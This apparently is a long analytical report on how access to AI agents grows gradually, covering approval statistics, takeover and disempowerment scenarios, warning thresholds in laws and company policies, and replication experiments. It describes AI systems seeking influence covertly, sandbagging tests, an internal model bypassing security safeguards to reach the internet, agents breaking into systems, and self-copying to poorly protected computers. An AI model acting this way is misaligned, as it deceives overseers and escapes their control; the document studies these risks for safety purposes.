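Restoring the checks is harder than keeping them would have been. The firm would have to pay $100,000 a year again, and perhaps another $200,000 to hire and train people for work that nobody there remembers how to do. If the owner wants to recover the $200,000 within two years, restoring the checks makes sense only if mistakes cost at least $200,000 a year. Keeping them would have made sense if mistakes cost just over $100,000 a year.

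A firm also has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster it would share with everyone else. Suppose that without checks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that costs the firm $10 million. This adds $10,000 to the expected cost of mistakes, so the firm still drops the checks. If 10,000 firms use the same system and their faults are independent, about ten firms suffer in a typical year, and banks and insurers can probably cope. If a single fault strikes all of them, they lose $100 billion at once. Each firm's expected loss is the same in both cases, so no firm has a financial reason to prefer the safer arrangement.

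### How much access people give agents

The best evidence about the early steps comes from programming, where agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that an agent saves little time if it keeps stopping to wait for a click. People tend to overstate their care, so the true figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agents' work. When the agents went beyond their task, a person had usually approved the action.

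Usage records show a similar change. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released better models, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons besides its ability. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

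Anthropic has since made machine approval the norm. In March 2026 it began a trial of "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that all users could choose it by July. In August it became the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people had been approving 97% of requests, and that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused all of that increase, because the keenest users may have switched first.

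There was also a safety argument for the change. In Anthropic's tests, people noticed only 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. If those figures hold in ordinary use, keeping the human check would have been more dangerous. The gradual handover is hard to oppose because a step that reduces human control can also reduce accidents.

Checking everything also becomes impractical as agents do more. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes human review as the bottleneck once agents work for hours or many run in parallel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, saying people cannot approve every action in long and complex chains. It recommends keeping human decisions for risky, sensitive or irreversible actions, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so that autonomy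 is "earned rather than granted by default". This is sensible advice for each agent, but following it means handing over access a little at a time. A good record on small payments is weak evidence that a system has no rare fault or that it would behave well with much more power.

Outside programming, agents have had much less access so far. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that agents took using its models and found that nearly half were in software engineering. Finance and online shopping each made up no more than a few percent. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% (about 8,000) seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Some agents traded cryptocurrency with little supervision, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made all these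 classifications and could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but people can ask a chatbot questions without giving it permission to move money. The figures from Anthropic and the programmers also don't measure how much authority armies, banks or electricity companies have given to AI, which matters far more for a catastrophe. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement leaves open many smaller grants of authority, such as letting AI decide which warnings a commander sees.

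### Three accounts of where this could lead

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people might lose control of a society that runs on AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved steadily and no AI system tried to seize power. The accounts make different assumptions about the two conditions:

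| Account | Generality | Access | Why people can't undo the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Systems that understand the world in detail and outdo people at reaching measurable goals | Companies, police, government and eventually armies | People can no longer understand or compete with the systems, or a wave of failures leaves the systems in charge |
| Kasirzadeh | Many different systems, none of which has to be general | Each system affects only part of the economy, politics or the military | Society has become too fragile to recover from a shock |
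| Kulveit and colleagues | Systems that can together replace people in nearly all mental work | Most of the economy, culture and government | Companies and states no longer need people, who therefore have nothing to bargain with |

Christiano's story has two parts. In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer *reported* crimes, than at reaching the goals they care about, such as fewer crimes. An AI system that managed a police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. The purchasing system in the example might cut spending by choosing parts that break after the warranty ends. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for them to do this unaided, so they give that job to AI systems, which also pursue measurable goals. Meanwhile, people are getting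 richer, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well and seem helpful. They behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. The systems eventually take control using access that people gave them years earlier.

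In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would miss the ending, in which AI systems control armies that humanity can't defeat. Christiano agreed that he had understated this, and said military control was a central example of what he meant by influence. So the change he describes is gradual only at first, and by the end the AI systems have both very general abilities and very broad access. He also wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the underlying technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

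Of the three accounts, only Kasirzadeh's might not require general intelligence. She imagines a world in 2040 in which convincing fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, hackers can get into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate and drift into war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems, whose competence can vary.

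The scenario is less gradual than her definition suggests. It includes a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe in almost any year. The story therefore mainly shows how such an event could cause the permanent collapse of a weakened society, not that small harms would be enough on their own. The AI systems in it also maintain and improve themselves and do a large share of human work, so they may be general as a group even if no single system is.

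Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose spending guides what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did these people's work, they would lose this leverage even if no law changed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

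They also argue that trying to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and give everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The argument depends on AI having a great deal of general ability, however, because people keep some leverage as long as there is important work that only they can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that a catastrophe requires general intelligence, but a much better one to the idea that a single system must hold broad resources. In all three accounts AI ends up with broad access, but thousands of systems may share it, each with no more than its job requires. Limiting each system's permissions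 would reduce the damage any one could do, but wouldn't stop their combined share of the work from growing.

### Losing control at different levels

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to do its job even though no AI has replaced the judge.

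Chin and colleagues think that staying in control requires four things, which are easiest to see in the purchasing example:

- The owner must be able to set goals and change them, for instance by deciding to buy from local suppliers.
- The firm must be able to observe what is happening, decide what to do and act. It loses part of this ability if everything the owner knows about suppliers comes from the AI system.
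- The firm must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. If it has dismissed its buyers, a week-long failure of the system might stop production.
- The goals of the firm's parts must fit together. A system that saves money on parts may be working against a factory that needs them to last.

A person or group can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The owner who no longer understands the firm's purchasing might still be able to close that department or sell the firm. Losses at the lower levels don't require anything close to superintelligence. Chin and colleagues' examples include an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount against company policy, organisations that cut staff because they mistakenly believed AI could replace them, and people whose skills fade after they rely on AI for a long time. They conclude that loss of control in this sense has existed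 for many years.

This supports the view that loss of control doesn't require general intelligence, but partly by broadening the term. An unwanted discount would be a very minor deviation on Apollo's scale. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether losses at low levels add up to a loss at the highest, and we can't settle that by defining the term. If 10,000 firms each lost control of their purchasing to different systems, most of the economy could carry on while a few of them recovered. But if they all depended on one system and had all dismissed their buyers, nobody would be left to help.

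### Legal control

AI systems cannot vote or legally own a company. A business owner can switch off an AI bookkeeper at any time, and voters can elect a government that restricts such systems. People who have only delegated work to AI may therefore not seem to have given up control.

Legal authority is a strong safeguard in the early stages, when a clerk can still take over the payments at short notice. But to use it well, people need accurate information and someone who will carry out their orders. Christiano imagines investors who own profitable companies and try to influence the world with the money, while AI advisers mislead them about what they are achieving. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, politicians still pass the laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Knight Capital's managers had complete legal control over their trading program but couldn't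 stop it for 45 minutes.

Honest AI advisers could strengthen legal control, since an owner could use one system to inspect another. This would largely address Christiano's concern, because his story assumes that people have failed to make AI do what they intend. It would do less to address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who think that competition would push people out even if every adviser were honest. For example, an honest adviser might correctly tell the owner that restoring human checks would bankrupt the firm.

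### Reversing harmful grants

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual catastrophe treat society as too passive. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may stop or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

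The criticism fairly describes what the two scenarios emphasize, but it is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe uses a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and redistribution at length, though mostly to explain how they could backfire. Jedlička doesn't think resistance guarantees safety either. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

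In the purchasing example, the main obstacle to reversal is that a firm acting alone would lose money. A law could remove this obstacle by requiring every firm to check its payments, because then no rival could gain $75,000 by dropping the checks. Governments already impose many rules of this kind. But a national law would not stop competition from abroad, and Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. To avoid this, they would need an agreement with their rivals and a way to verify it.

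In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people could no longer reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workers would be able to stop them. Shulman thinks a long period of partial control is unlikely, because people with fairly trustworthy AI will use it to correct earlier mistakes, and people who have lost the power to correct them will soon lose almost everything else. On his view, the gradual handover lasts for a limited period in which people can still reverse it, and they might use that time well.

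Preventing small failures could even make this period harder to recognise. Christiano points out that people who are good at fixing minor problems may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to change course. The purchasing firm would have the same difficulty, because if its system made very few mistakes, the owner would have little reason to keep the last person who could replace it.

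### Limits that firms set for themselves

Companies don't want to lose money or customers, so they have their own reasons to restrict AI agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected survey answers about 86 agents that organisations were using or trying out, and interviewed 20 teams. The study found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers often gave up some capability to keep an agent predictable, and some tried agents on their own employees before letting customers use them. Individual programmers set limits too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrator rights over a computer.

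This is good evidence against the idea that people hand over whatever an agent asks for, but the reasons for the limits are less reassuring. The developers' biggest problem was that agents were unreliable, so they will probably loosen the limits as agents improve. Productivity was a reason for using agents in 80% of cases, and keeping agents to short chains of steps with frequent human checks reduces it. The survey ended in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. 82.2% of programmers said they were far more willing to grant access in an isolated environment, but such an environment protects only against harm that can't spread beyond it.

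Self-interest also leads firms to set limits on access that are too loose. The firm in the example stops granting access when its own expected losses exceed its savings, and it ignores most of the harm a shared failure would do to everyone else. Banks have the same incentive to underestimate shared risks, which is one reason governments regulate them. Self-interest should therefore prevent many careless grants of access, particularly those that would hurt the firm quickly and visibly, but it offers little protection against a rare failure that would strike every firm at once.

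### Whether slow harm is a catastrophe

A society might hand most of its decisions to AI and be pleased with the result. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could keep their wealth, or even become much richer, while losing influence over what the economy does. They call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses have bid up the price of land and energy. California's definition of a catastrophe would cover neither kind of disempowerment as a whole, because it requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident.

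Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety could reasonably deny that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose its own future. Even setting that value judgement aside, it would be dangerous because people's comfort would depend on institutions that no longer needed them. If those institutions changed, people could not use strikes, taxes or votes to force them to change back.

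Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly harm can spread, but trade and travel recovered within a few years, so a collapse that nobody could reverse would need some further cause.

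A slow handover can also end in sudden harm. The 10,000 firms might save $75,000 each for ten years and see no sign of trouble, then together lose $100 billion in a day because of a single fault. If the same system had also been ordering fuel for power stations and medicines for hospitals, many people could die before anyone found staff who remembered how to place those orders.

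## Whether the danger can be seen before the conditions are met

The 10,000 firms in the last example had ten good years and then a disaster. A more hopeful view is that a system that gains access and ability gradually should give plenty of warning, because it will make small mistakes before it can make large ones. An agent with harmful goals, for example, should get caught stealing $50 before it is able to steal $50 million. Each failure would give people a reason to tighten the rules. Commercial flying became safe in much this way, as investigators studied crashes and near misses and airlines changed their practices.

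Some events of 2026 fit this view. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did little lasting damage, and people eventually discovered the break-ins. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced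 models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so only OpenAI's case is a clear example of a small failure leading to a response. Both companies decided for themselves how long to wait. The hopeful view holds in general only if small failures come before large ones, and people notice the small ones and act on them in time.

### Gains that nobody sees

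An AI system might hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is hard to rule out because a model can fake weakness simply by failing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated 18 models for strategic deception, including sandbagging. Most gave little cause for concern, but several models that reason at length before answering reached the laboratory's warning zone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its safety argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Among the argument's limitations, Anthropic lists that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

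Tests can also fail because they are too easy, even without deception. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but it did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. METR concluded from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

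Even accurate test scores can give little warning if a catastrophe requires several abilities at once. Suppose a plan has five steps, each needing a different ability, and a system's chance of success is the same at every step:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

The score on each step less than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the plan becomes 19 times as likely to work. The change is even sharper if one ability is missing. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at four steps and never at the fifth has no chance of completing the plan, but its chance rises to 59% once it learns the fifth as well as the others. The replication tests showed something similar. Claude models could break into the target computer nine months before they could usually start a working copy on it,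 so anyone who had watched only the break-ins would have seen no change.

People who know which ability an AI system lacks can watch for it, which is a good reason to test each part of a dangerous task separately. This works less well when the system lacks access, because a firm can remove a payment limit in an afternoon, while a new ability usually takes months of training.

### A lead that stays steady

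Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even if everybody can see AI improving steadily, one project might get far enough ahead to overpower all the others. He was responding to people who thought that gradual progress, spread across many companies and countries, would keep any one of them from gaining such a lead.

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had appeared. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology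 companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo expected the leading AI project's lead to grow, because it could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Even if progress was gradual, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

In his story, the leading companies "go quiet" early on and stop sharing their findings. Outsiders would therefore know little about the leading systems when they most needed that information.

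Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year, so they are three years behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. That is very difficult if most of its progress comes from public research, which speeds up its rivals nearly as much.

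A narrower worry remains after this correction. Kokotajlo thinks that doing about 30% of the important research at the start would probably be enough to give one company a decisive lead. He also points out that a company could gain control of a government without defeating it in a war, through lobbying and other means, perhaps after the company's own AI systems had gained control of the company. He has since become less interested in decisive leads than in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. Such a point could come long before anything looked like a takeover.

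Rapid progress in AI is a problem even if nobody gets ahead of the rest. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, by Tom Davidson, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Much more capable systems would follow within another year. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* argues that progress can be continuous and still dangerously fast. By comparison, more than four years passed between the European Commission's proposal for an AI law in April 2021 and August 2025, when its rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

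### The odds of noticing in time

A simple example illustrates the hopeful view that people will get some warning. Suppose a system takes ten steps to go from harmless to dangerous, and people have an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of noticing at least one.

Smaller steps don't improve these odds if they are also harder to spot. If the system takes 100 steps and people have a 2% chance of noticing each, there is about a 13% chance that no one notices any of them.

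A shared blind spot makes it much more likely that every step goes unnoticed. Suppose that in half of all cases the system works where nobody is watching, and in the other half people notice each step with a probability of 40%. The average is still 20% a step, but the chance that every step goes unnoticed rises from 11% to 50%, because the ten chances to notice are no longer independent. Ten monitoring programs that run on the same AI model could easily share a blind spot, and so could ten people who all wrongly believe that a system has no internet connection, as in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

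A warning also prevents harm only if the response to it works. Suppose one warning in four leads to a response that works. People then have a 5% chance of stopping the process at each step, and it runs to the end 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If responses take so long that only warnings from the first five steps are useful, that figure rises to 77%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that people could nearly always get a warning and still usually fail to prevent the harm.

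Anthropic's attempt to measure the pace of its own progress shows that acceleration can be hard to notice even for people looking for it. One of the company's safety thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's account changed across three versions of its share sale prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had good reason not to wait for proof, because test scores can show faster progress only after the research that produced them is over.

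METR had seen Anthropic's confidential figures by then. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public has little chance of judging whether a threshold has been crossed if experts with this much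 access can't agree.

### What legal thresholds measure

A threshold is meant to make warning depend less on luck. People decide in advance what to measure and what to do when the measurement reaches a certain level. Whether this works depends on what they measure.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is training compute, and the act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria that include a model's size, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The act presumes a high reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. A separate part of the act covers high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, however narrow the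 system is. The act exempts military systems.

Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties for models with systemic risk. As Stix and colleagues note, loss of control is one of the risks that companies must assess and reduce under the code. The code also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It looks well beyond a compute threshold, listing possible sources of risk such as self-replication, access to tools and infrastructure, and interactions with other AI systems. Signatories agree to revisit their assessment if a model gains new tools or people start using it in a materially different way.

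California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, but they choose their own thresholds of ability. Developers of frontier models must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including some cases of loss of control. The law therefore covers failures as well as the size of a model, but some kinds of incident count only if they injured or killed somebody.

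Compute is a crude measure of danger, but unlike the other measures, it can give warning before a system exists, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. It is also much harder to fake than a low test score. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year.

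### What companies measure

AI companies mostly set thresholds for ability in particular domains. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research. It also describes an exploratory approach to models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

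None of these levels requires a system to be good at everything, so the companies evidently think AI could become dangerous before AGI. But they apply the thresholds to their own leading models, which are all general.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
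- AI that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.
- AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive.
- AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

The threshold for sensitive assets is unusual because it depends on a system's access as well as its ability, so a moderately capable system could cross it if people trusted it with enough access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety, and later to AI used in government.

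Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the yearly gain, because it means fitting two years of improvement into one. If improvements in computing and methods would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and acknowledged that it has been hard to define precisely. Under the new version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

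The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, looks at the combination of the deployment environment, the source of the threat (such as a malicious user or the model itself) and the abilities that would make harm possible. Its "red lines" mark outcomes it considers intolerable, and its "yellow lines" give early warning. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled use, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower. In July 2025 no model had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry.

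### How replication lost its place

The ability to replicate used to be a threshold of its own. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt by itself. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger safeguards, because it no longer thought replication at the level it first considered was dangerous enough to require them. None of the four current thresholds mentions replication. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented computers, but the company dropped that level in 2025. OpenAI studies replication as a research category, with no threshold that requires safeguards.

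A reasonable case for this is that a weak model that copies itself is a nuisance comparable to ordinary malicious software, while a strong one should cross the thresholds for hacking or AI research anyway. But the companies made these changes before open-weight models could replicate from start to finish in experiments. The Shanghai laboratory has done the opposite. Its July 2025 results placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone for replication, and its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

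### What happens when a model crosses a line

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as including a commitment to pause. The version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it had or was about to have a model past the AI research threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if every competitor that had or would soon have such a model had strong safety measures that Anthropic still had to match.

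Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. The same pressure leads the firms in the purchasing example to drop their checks. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company has replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, but praises it for admitting this openly.

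The delay in November shows that a company can slow down without a binding commitment, and since April the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to do so. But outsiders can't rely on a decision that the company is free to reverse. Meeting the AI research threshold on 10 November did not by itself require a pause. The company's own plan at that threshold consists of ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outside experts review. These should make later warnings easier to see, but Anthropic would still decide how to respond.

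Legislation could take some of that decision away from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but asks for laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on AI that improves itself. By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's article that month, *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of that act's measures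 would take 18 months to start, which is half of Davidson's three years.

### A small model that replicates

An open-weight model could be able to copy itself to poorly protected computers before anyone has used it for an attack, so there would be no incident to report. In an experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), copied itself to such computers across four countries.

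The compute thresholds would probably miss it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Liu and colleagues report that Alibaba trained its much larger Qwen3-max on 36 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, the small model would need

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a little over half of the European threshold and about 6% of California's. The European Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but someone would first have to test it and report the result.

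Company frameworks wouldn't help much either, because each company applies its framework to its own models. The Shanghai laboratory would be the most likely to give a warning. It tests other developers' models, including one with only 7 billion parameters in 2025, and it looks for replication, among other things. But it can't make another company withhold a model, and if its warning comes after the weights are public, they can't be recalled.

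### Agents that each pass

Spera's theorem shows that individually harmless agents can be dangerous as a group. A compute threshold can't detect this danger. If all the agents run on one very large model, that model will already exceed the threshold because of its own training compute, whether or not the group is dangerous. If they run on twenty small models, each model will fall below the threshold, and nobody adds up their training compute.

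Domain thresholds have the same problem, and adding up abilities is harder than adding up compute. Stix and colleagues don't attempt it, and their analysis leaves out both how capabilities combine and where thresholds for them should lie. A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose tests out of 100 give two systems these scores:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Replication | Average | Lowest score |
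|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 10 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A rule that any score above 80 is dangerous would block A's release and allow B's. A also has a slightly higher average. But if a route to catastrophe needs all three abilities, the lowest score matters most, and B is more dangerous. If the scores are the percentage chances of completing each part, B would complete all three about 22% of the time and A about 8%. The right rule depends on the route, and nobody has a complete list of routes. The same difficulty arises whether one system has all the abilities or several systems share them.

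Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress avoids the problem by measuring a result. A thousand agents that together doubled the pace would cross it, even if each one looked unimpressive. Measuring results is a promising approach for groups of agents, but it gives late warning, because the group has to produce the result before anyone can measure it. Such a late warning would be useless for some results, such as a successful attack on a power grid.

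The other schemes at least mention the issue. Under the European code, companies should consider interactions with other systems. The Shanghai laboratory tested groups of agents that worked together on fraud, but didn't place them in a zone because it couldn't assess collusion from the ability of individual models. Neither approach would be much use for agents that belong to different companies and first interact after release.

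### A system whose access grows after release

The purchasing system from the earlier example passes every test on the day of its release, when it only gives advice. Its weights stay the same over the next few years, but 10,000 firms let it pay invoices, then choose suppliers, then place orders for power stations and hospitals.

The system's training compute doesn't change either, so it would stay on the same side of California's threshold, although the state would hear about some kinds of serious incident afterwards. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come years before the change, so the regulator would miss it unless it reviewed the system again. The system would reach a higher level under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework only if the new tools made it better at something in the domains they list.

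If all the firms were in the EU, they would just meet the act's threshold of 10,000 businesses for presuming high reach. But that threshold doesn't measure what the businesses let the system do. A model that writes birthday greetings for 10,000 bakeries has the same reach by this count as one that runs 10,000 purchasing departments. The commitment in the code to reassess a model when its use changes addresses this better, as long as the developer learns of the change.

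Anthropic's threshold for sensitive assets is the closest match for this case. It could apply to the purchasing system even if the system's abilities didn't improve, provided it was already moderately capable of pursuing goals and deceiving people. The threshold wouldn't apply to a system that was dangerous only because of a bug. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a system's access could grow considerably between reports.

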